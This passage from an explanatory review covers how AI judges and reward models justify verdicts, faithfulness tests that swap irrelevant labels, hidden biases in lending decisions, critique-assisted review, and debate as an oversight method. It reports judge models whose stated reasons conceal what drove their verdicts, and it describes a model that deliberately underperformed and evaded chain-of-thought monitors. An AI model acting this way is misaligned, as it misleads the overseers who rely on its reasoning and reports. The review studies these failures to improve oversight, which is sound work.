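The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which limits how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. To create training data, the researchers sample eight judgements of each pair of responses. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, they pair the best-scoring judgement with the worst, always ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. If all eight are right, they pair the judgements with the best and worst justifications, provided the gap is large enough. The reward model then learns from these pairs of judgements by direct preference optimization, as Con-J did.

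An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for a version whose training examples depended on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, where a case counted as correct only if the model judged it correctly with the responses in both orders, the scores were 52.0% and 48.3%. The training also reduced the effect of response order, although no part of it targeted this. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs the model judged correctly in both orders rose from 53.6% before training to 62.9% afterwards.

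Sun and colleagues also checked whether the justifications changed when the evidence did. They edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then had the model judge the pair again. A Llama model updated its assessment of that issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. The share of justifications that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. However, the researchers caution that a justification can be accurate and well supported without showing how the model reached its verdict.

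### When the annotator missed a good reason

Human explanations are usually incomplete. An annotator who has found two serious faults may not write down a third, and a model that gives only the third will appear to be wrong. A low score for matching the human explanation can therefore mean either that the model's reasons are poor or that the human explanation is incomplete.

One of Wang and colleagues' cases shows how a valid point can be left out. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister. Both responses discuss Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. An annotator noticed that Hurd, another of her ministers, was actually called Douglas. GPT-5 made a similar criticism, but the step that split the explanations into points had discarded the annotator's remark as extraneous. GPT-5 still scored 100% because it also found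 the three remaining points. If it had given the remark about Hurd instead of one of those three, it would have lost a third of its score. The remark doesn't explain the verdict, because it applies to both responses, but the checklist for the ads included a fault that didn't support the verdict either.

A reference can also depend on how the annotators read the request. In the advertising case, the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying what to count. The experts took it to mean characters, and three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags are included. All four ads together have fewer than 100 words. A model that took the limit to mean words would lose credit for a reasonable interpretation.

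The methods differ in how they treat valid reasons that the annotator missed. Suppose an annotator gave two main reasons, and a model with the correct verdict gives one of them. In the last column of the table, the model gives a valid reason that the annotator missed before giving the annotator's reason.

| Method | Matching reason only | Unlisted valid reason, then matching reason |
|---|---|---|
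| Wang and colleagues | Reward of 0.50 | Reward of 0.25 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | F1 of 0.67, bonus | F1 of 0.50, no bonus |
| Lai and colleagues | Passes if the matching reason was the decisive one | Same |
| *EnGRICH*, if its checklist has the same two reasons | Score of 0.67 | Score of 0.67 |

In the first two methods, the extra reason makes the judgement look worse. Wang and colleagues' reward falls by half because the matching reason now comes second, but it would stay at 0.50 if the extra reason came last. With F1, the bonus disappears whatever the order.

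*EnGRICH* ignores anything outside its checklist, so it doesn't penalize extra reasons, whether valid or false. Its generator has learned from many annotators and writes each checklist from the responses, so it might include a point that one annotator overlooked. But it will probably leave out the kinds of reasons that annotators rarely write down.

Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but they consider this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. They infer that good judges largely agree on the decisive reason, since strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have low rates of spurious correctness. Those low rates are weak evidence about human reasons, because a language model wrote the references and similar models may favour similar arguments. Strong models may still usually find the main reason. Wang and colleagues' figure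 of about 40% is compatible with that, since their measure also counts minor reasons.

DECERT goes furthest towards meeting the objection. A true claim can improve a justification even if no annotator made it. Sun and colleagues also found that training the model without human reasons brought its own reasons closer to human ones. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the score for matching human reasons rose from 0.206 to 0.262, but only to 0.221 without the contrasts between correct judgements.

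But coverage still depends on a list of issues, which a language model now writes. If the model overlooks an issue, a justification that raises it does not increase its coverage. Language models were also unreliable in the test on 49 cases, where researchers asked them directly whether a critique was sound. DECERT uses narrower questions, such as whether a quoted passage supports a claim, which may be easier to answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the issues DECERT finds still depend on the reliability and biases of the models that look for them.

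## Does the explanation disclose what drove the verdict?

A justification can be accurate, and even match the reasons people gave, without showing why the model reached its verdict. Suppose a user asks why bread rises. Response 1 is "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps." Response 2 is "Yeast puffs up the dough with gas." A judge model also sees a note dating Response 1 to 2025 and Response 2 to 1950. It picks Response 1, saying that it explains where the gas comes from. When a researcher swaps only the dates and runs the model again, it picks Response 2, saying that it is shorter and easier to follow.

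Both of these (invented) justifications are true of the responses, but the date decided the verdict and neither justification mentions it. A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the verdict, so these two are accurate but unfaithful. An evaluator who saw only one of them could not tell that it was unfaithful. Wang and colleagues consider this a common problem with generative reward models, whose written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of leading to it.

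### Swapping the labels

The bread example follows the standard test of faithfulness for judge models. Researchers attach an irrelevant label, or cue, to each response and record the verdict and justification. They then swap the labels and run the model again. If the verdict changes, the labels caused the change, because nothing else was different. Finally, they check whether the justification mentions the labels. Contrastive explanations also rely on changing the input, but the change is to the response itself.

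Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on two general language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions that ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The labels gave each text a made-up date (2025 or 1950) or source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown).

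On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42% when it had the 1950 label. The difference of 30 percentage points is the verdict shift rate:

verdict shift rate = share choosing response 1 with label a − share choosing response 1 with label b

Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. GPT-4o also favoured ELI5 answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source, by 18 points.

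The second measure is the cue acknowledgement rate, the share of justifications that mention the label. It was zero for both models, both datasets and every label. The justifications instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it as the net difference above. If 40 of 100 verdicts move towards the newer answer and 10 move towards the older one, 50 have flipped but the calculated shift is only 30 points, so the paper's figures are minimums for the share that flipped.

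They also show that GPT-4o would have mentioned the date in at least 15% of its justifications if it had done so whenever the labels changed its verdict. A 30-point shift means that GPT-4o gave different verdicts on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. For each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without labels, so the labels changed at least 30 of the 200 verdicts.

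A date can be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than a stranger. This could make the verdicts more reasonable, but it doesn't justify omitting the preference from the explanation, since a model that preferred newer science could have given that as its reason. Judges do disclose some of their biases. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), they openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Disclosure helps evaluators because they can look up a citation that the model gives as its reason, but can't question a preference that the justification leaves out.

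A more serious limitation is that the prompt asked for the chosen response first and the reason second, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. Most generative reward models write the justification first, and these results don't show whether that order would make the justification reveal more about what drove the choice.

### Six models and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the verdict shift for the LitBench stories in percentage points, with the acknowledgement rate in brackets.

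| Judge model | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The date changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice on at least 71 of the 100 pairs, but none of its justifications mentioned the date. Qwen had the highest acknowledgement rate in the table, 13% for education, but by the same reasoning as before, it would have needed a rate of at least 37% to disclose every verdict that the label changed. Claude 3 Haiku also showed a 29-point preference for stories labelled as the work of an older author, yet no model mentioned age in any justification on LitBench.

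Gender labels never appeared in the justifications either, but they shifted the verdicts by only −6 to +4 points. A justification can be faithful without mentioning a label that had no effect on the verdict, so a low acknowledgement rate is a problem only when the labels change the verdicts. With 100 pairs for each arrangement of labels, a shift of a few points may be chance.

On ELI5, two models disclosed the labels much more often. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's justifications and 57% of Qwen's, although their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Education appeared in 58% and 76%. The other four models' justifications never mentioned the date and rarely mentioned education. Averaged over all models and labels, verdicts shifted by about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, while the share of justifications that acknowledged the label fell from 10% on ELI5 to 2% on LitBench.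 The researchers suggest that models rely more on hidden shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. If so, justifications disclose the least on questions of taste, where evaluators also have the fewest facts to check.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it mattered. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 justifications and Gemma in 25%, but Qwen's verdicts moved by only −3 points and Gemma's by 0. A model might mention a label just to identify a response. Mention rates and verdict shifts are also averaged separately, so they don't show whether the justifications that mention the date accompany the verdicts that the date changed.

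The six judges were general models that newer ones have since replaced, and none was trained as a reward model. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 kinds of bias in verdicts and found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, was still highly susceptible to several.

### Do set criteria help?

One possible remedy is to make the model judge on named criteria, which leaves it less room to give a convenient reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open models that compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. The same language model had written both summaries in each pair, so they were similar in quality. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 ties and the other 92.

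The judges saw each pair under several conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as the work of older summarising software. (In these pairs, the second label was actually false.)
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** badges that look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the swapped labels first, then the original ones.

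The researchers also compared three ways of judging. In the first, the model gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it collected evidence before scoring. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge picked the summary that carried the "language model" label in the Truth condition, first when it saw no labels and then when it saw them.

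| Judge | Direct verdict | Set criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 → 1,000 | 97 → 680 | 34 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 → 860 | 110 → 660 | 37 → 42 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 → 1,000 | 206 → 920 | 93 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 → 750 | 168 → 867 | 58 → 68 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 → 1,000 | 142 → 805 | 50 → 51 |

For every model, the labels changed more verdicts when the judge used set criteria. Using the same criteria on the same summaries, Gemma called 840 pairs a tie without labels and only 215 with them. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that criteria can amplify rationalisation. A heading such as "fluency" lets the model give an acceptable-sounding reason for a preference that came from something else.

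But this comparison exaggerates the harm. Judges giving direct verdicts never declared a tie, so they started near an even split and could shift by only about 500 verdicts. Three of them shifted as far as they could. With labels, four of the five models picked the labelled summary less often under set criteria than in direct verdicts. The criteria made the judges more cautious when there were no labels, but that caution didn't last once labels appeared.

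The Flip results are also puzzling. Gemma, using set criteria, picked the same summary 683 times after the labels were swapped, compared with 680 before. If it favoured whichever summary had the "language model" label, the swap should have reversed its preference. The badges in the Placebo condition also shifted many verdicts. Irrelevant information clearly affected these judges, but the experiment doesn't establish that they were responding to what the labels meant. When the two summaries were identical, the judges called at least 97.6% of pairs a tie despite the labels, which suggests that labels have most effect when there is some small difference a judge can use to justify a preference.

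Explanations can follow a label even when the verdict doesn't change. In an automatic comparison of wording, Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label in about 43% of these cases, compared with 10% or less for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr.

### Fixing the evidence before scoring

In Proof-Before-Preference, the model first writes a short note on each response for each criterion and quotes the passage that supports the note, without giving scores or a verdict. The model cannot change these notes later. Next, it scores each response from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. Finally, the scores are added up to give the verdict, and a one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

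For the bread question, a note on completeness might quote "gives off carbon dioxide" from Response 1 and "with gas" from Response 2. If none of the notes mentions the date, the model isn't permitted to use it in the scores. It also can't openly produce a verdict first and then find evidence to fit it.

With this procedure, the labels changed how often any judge picked the labelled summary by at most 10 in 1,000. Swapped labels and meaningless badges had just as little effect. The judges revised 5–22% of their verdicts in the Reveal-After condition, compared with 76–85% for direct verdicts and 76–82% with set criteria.

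Much of this stability comes from ties. The judges called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, and labels would never change the verdict of a judge that always did so. According to the people who checked these summaries, a tie was usually the right answer. But the comparison of methods doesn't show whether judges using the procedure would still find the better response when there is one, which evaluators normally need them to do. The study also covered only summaries and small models, and reported no confidence intervals.

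The procedure also doesn't guarantee a faithful justification. The model can still see the labels while it takes notes, so they may influence which passages it quotes. It may not fully follow the instruction to use only the notes. A quotation may also fail to support the note beside it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models checking citations accepted claims that the cited passage didn't warrant. But an evaluator can at least compare each note with the passage it quotes. If someone already knows that a label is irrelevant, removing it from the prompt is simpler than using this procedure.

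### Reasoning written before the answer

Research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, shows that reasons can be incomplete even when they are written first. Turpin and colleagues provided early evidence in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The Silent Judge*, they biased models towards a particular answer, and the models justified that answer in their reasoning without revealing the bias.

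Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint containing the answer, then compared the results. The models often used the hint, but their reasoning rarely acknowledged it. RM-R1 and similar reward models also reason at length, but that alone is no reason to expect them to disclose more of what drove their verdicts.

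Incomplete reasoning can still influence the verdict, however, even if it also serves partly to defend it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied fact-checking with a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict in place and had the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. In another test, the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification. But when the researchers didn't intervene, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.

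More capable models may disclose less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and they don't concern judging responses. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

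### Is a checkable argument enough?

Some researchers reply that an evaluator needs to know only whether the argument for the verdict is sound, not what drove the verdict. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes research showing that language models, like people, name only some of the causes of a decision, and cites a position paper that proposes judging explanations by whether someone can act on them. Sun and colleagues' method, DECERT, likewise scores only the argument.

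The reply is right about a single case with a decisive, checkable reason. In the maths problem about soldiers building a line, a justification that pointed out the subtraction mistake would settle the matter because the evaluator can do the subtraction, even if the model had really chosen the other answer for its tidy layout.

The bread question is harder because each response has a real advantage. "It explains where the gas comes from" and "it is easier to follow" are both true, and either could support a verdict. An evaluator who checks them won't learn that the date determined which one the model used. The evaluator has to decide whether completeness or simplicity matters more to this user, and the justification covers only one side of that choice.

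The reply fails when the evaluator wants to know whether the model is biased across many cases. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications and left the financial details unchanged. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, and said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved it. A loan officer who read either decision alone would find a relevant financial argument based on a correct figure.

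Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. Where the decision flipped, its explanation mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In a sample of 20 applications, a bias this small would change the expected number of approvals by less than one, so even a careful reader would probably miss it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* distinguishes random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, from systematic errors, which all lean the same way. A reviewer who approves every plausible justification can let the same systematic error through hundreds of times.

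To find such errors, Arcuschin and colleagues compare a model's decisions on many pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. A separate language model call reads 30 inputs and suggests what might influence the decisions, such as gender, religion or formal writing. The method then creates the paired versions and tests whether the changed decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain. It reports a factor as an unverbalised bias only if the model being tested cites that factor in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

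Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions), the method found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and new ones such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. The models often cited the factors that influenced them. "Bias" here means only a consistent influence on decisions. Speaking Spanish may be a good reason to hire someone for one job and irrelevant to another, so a person still has to decide whether the influence is justified.

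The method can find only influences that the language model suggests. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks instead for a pattern in a judge model's internal numbers that accompanies biased scoring, and tests whether changing that pattern changes the scores. This approach doesn't depend on the judge mentioning the bias.

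## Do model-written critiques help people find flaws?

A critique can help an evaluator even if it doesn't show what drove the model's verdict, if the evaluator can check the flaws it lists. OpenAI researchers tested this kind of help in two early experiments, on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024, and both times people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws than people working alone. Neither experiment measured how often critiques lead people to reject good work, which matters just as much for judging well.

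### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate critiques that people had written of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the story is set in a video game, because the king is Steve from Minecraft.

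Labellers had to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. For each question, the researchers used a summary by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

With the model's help, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They took most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose. The table shows the results for the deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers also judged which criticisms were valid.

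| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers wrote more criticisms in total, but the share that were valid hardly changed. This implies that the number of invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Labellers who saw critiques also judged the model's own summaries more harshly. They criticised 78% of the summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The study had no independent record of which summaries deserved criticism, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate or merely stricter. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some criticisms were nitpicks, and that a misleading critique of a good summary may look like a good critique of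 a poor one. They had first tried having people compare summaries, which is closer to what preference labellers do, but found that task harder to work with.

### Flaws the model leaves out

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques covered everything it could detect. They compared two ways of picking the better of two summaries. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary contained a flaw, which it can give without describing the flaw. The second used the model's critiques. People read them and judged which summary had the less serious flaw. The probability estimates led to better choices, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models. The researchers infer that the models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into their critiques.

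Another possible explanation is that the model, which learned from many labellers' summaries, may have recognised the style of someone whose work was often flawed without detecting any particular flaw. The result also depended on the task, as critiques led to better choices than the probability estimates did for addition and reading-comprehension questions. Still, a mild critique is weak evidence that the model detected nothing worse.

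### A critic for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out problems in ChatGPT's answers. In one example, a user wants a function that opens only files in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT points out that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. For instance, a file in "/safedir2" would pass the check.

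The researchers trained CriticGPT on code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, wrote an explanation of each, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

In the experiment, the human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, and they spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Some worked alone, while others started with the model's critique already filled in and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments, and less often added new ones. Other contractors then rated all the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

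CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT made. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

But CriticGPT also reported more invented problems, often called hallucinations, which aren't in the code, and more nitpicks, which are real but too minor to matter. The table compares the reviewers on bugs that ChatGPT itself made.

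| Reviewer | Completeness | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Teams of a person and CriticGPT found more problems than a person alone and reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT alone. People seem to have contributed mostly by removing bad comments, since the teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They missed some bad comments, and the researchers warn that an invented bug could lead someone to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

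### How many problems should a critic report?

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic keep quoting passages of the code and commenting on them, even when it would otherwise have stopped.

The search starts with four versions of a critique and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It extends each of these in four ways, again keeps the best two, and continues for four rounds, producing 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of:

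reward model score + m × number of quoted passages

The developer sets m, the amount added to a critique's reward model score for each comment it contains. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward model score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7 (invented figures). If m is 0.05, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.10 against 0.95. If m is 0.2, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.7 against 1.4.

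CriticGPT alone did not match the human–critic team's combination of completeness and accuracy at any setting. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data. The right setting for an evaluator depends on how much harm missed flaws and false leads would do. Someone checking code for security holes might accept five false leads to find one real flaw, but someone checking hundreds of short answers probably wouldn't.

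### Is someone who finds more flaws a better judge?

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

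CriticGPT probably found real problems that the first contractor had missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and seeing a critique may also have made reviewers more likely to object. The comparison can't separate these effects because nobody had independently established which answers were flawed.

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate them. It uses two rates: the hit rate, H, is the share of flawed responses that an evaluator rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound responses that they reject. Two quantities follow:

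d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity, written d′ or d-prime, measures how well the evaluator distinguishes flawed responses from sound ones. The evaluator's threshold for objecting is c, and a lower c means they need less evidence of a flaw before rejecting a response.

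The table gives invented results for an evaluator with and without critiques.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| With critiques, more false alarms | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| With critiques, no more false alarms | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

If false alarms rise from 20% to 40%, the evaluator catches a third more flaws but is no better at telling good responses from bad ones. She just objects more readily, and telling her to be stricter might have had the same effect. If false alarms stay at 20%, the critiques have made her better at telling good responses from bad ones.

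Being readier to object can still help when flaws are common. Suppose an evaluator goes from catching 60% of flawed responses to catching 80%, but also goes from wrongly rejecting 20% of sound responses to rejecting 40%. If 80 of 100 responses are flawed, she catches 16 more flawed responses and wrongly rejects four more sound ones, so her accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. If only 10 are flawed, she catches two more and wrongly rejects 18 more sound ones, so her accuracy falls from 78% to 62%.

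The tests with planted flaws and bugs can't show whether critiques make people better judges or only stricter, because every misleading summary and every piece of code in them contained a flaw. But labellers who found the planted flaw had to identify it, which takes more than strictness, so the critiques did give them useful information. An experiment that could settle the question would also need to include sound responses and have people accept or reject each one.

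In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026) found a shift in threshold among language models that check other models' work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke one, and when it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail an assistant gave about its supposed checks of the recommendation.

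Together, the models rejected over 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the explanation was. But more detailed explanations led some models to reject more good recommendations, and in the worst case false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. The two frontier models hardly changed. The researchers tested no people, and the explanations defended the recommendations instead of criticising them. So the experiment shows that explanations can shift a model's threshold for rejecting a recommendation, but it doesn't show whether critiques do the same to people.

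### When checking an answer makes people trust it more

A model can suggest what an evaluator should check instead of naming flaws. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), a study led by Modulo Research, tested this with 106 freelancers in the UK. Participants answered 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the participants also received six guiding questions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that particular answer.

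The guidance didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people could have done about as well by copying its answers.

In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many treated finding no contradictory evidence as support for the answer. One participant wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer from a usually reliable source, but only if the search was likely to reveal a mistake. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

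Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't, and participants who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which would improve accuracy without anyone detecting a mistake by the model. Another explanation is that harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

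### Two models on opposite sides

A person researching an answer may miss the best argument against it. In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

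In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while the models arguing over the answers could read the text. People answered correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

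Part of debate's advantage probably comes from the judge being unable to see the text, because one model can quote a passage that the other leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier research by Michael and colleagues, many errors in consultancies between people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage also weakens when judges can see the text. An evaluator comparing two chatbot responses can normally read both in full, and is more likely to lack knowledge of the subject than access to the text.

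Two later experiments tested people on subjects where they lacked knowledge or held mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. The participants could question the models during three rounds of argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic, and each person took part in only one session. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the models argued.

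| Study | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but consultancy didn't. In the second study, people who saw a debate gained 16 percentage points, but they started with much lower accuracy than those who had a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Their final advantage over the consultancy group was smaller, at about nine points.

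The COVID-19 experiment shows that a single argument can change many people's answers. Consultants arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of initially wrong answers, while those arguing for the wrong answer overturned 51% of initially right ones. Debate protected correct beliefs better, at least among participants with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates, although they were still overconfident. Sceptics improved with both debate and consultancy, and the difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant.

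In the second study, people's more confident decisions were right more often. Among people who saw debates, including those who also discussed them in groups, 61.3% of all decisions after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of decisions made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

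### When is a debate worth having?

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design, whereas a capable model giving its own answer is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a frontier model arguing for the answer it thought correct.

Their own preliminary experiment came close to this comparison, with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it and 73% for those who also read a short argument for each answer. The arguments may have helped a little, but people who read them still didn't outperform the model.

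*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the fairer comparison with AI judges. One model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected right answers about as often as before. This is an improvement in sensitivity, because a stricter threshold would also have made the judge reject more right answers.

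According to Elasky and colleagues, for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two combinations where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked answers less often once a critic was involved. Neither condition was met in those cases, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough.

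Even when a critic helps, a full debate may be unnecessary. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in this study, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit in fewer steps. Debate may not always be the best format either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average when two models worked through their disagreement together than when the models debated, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

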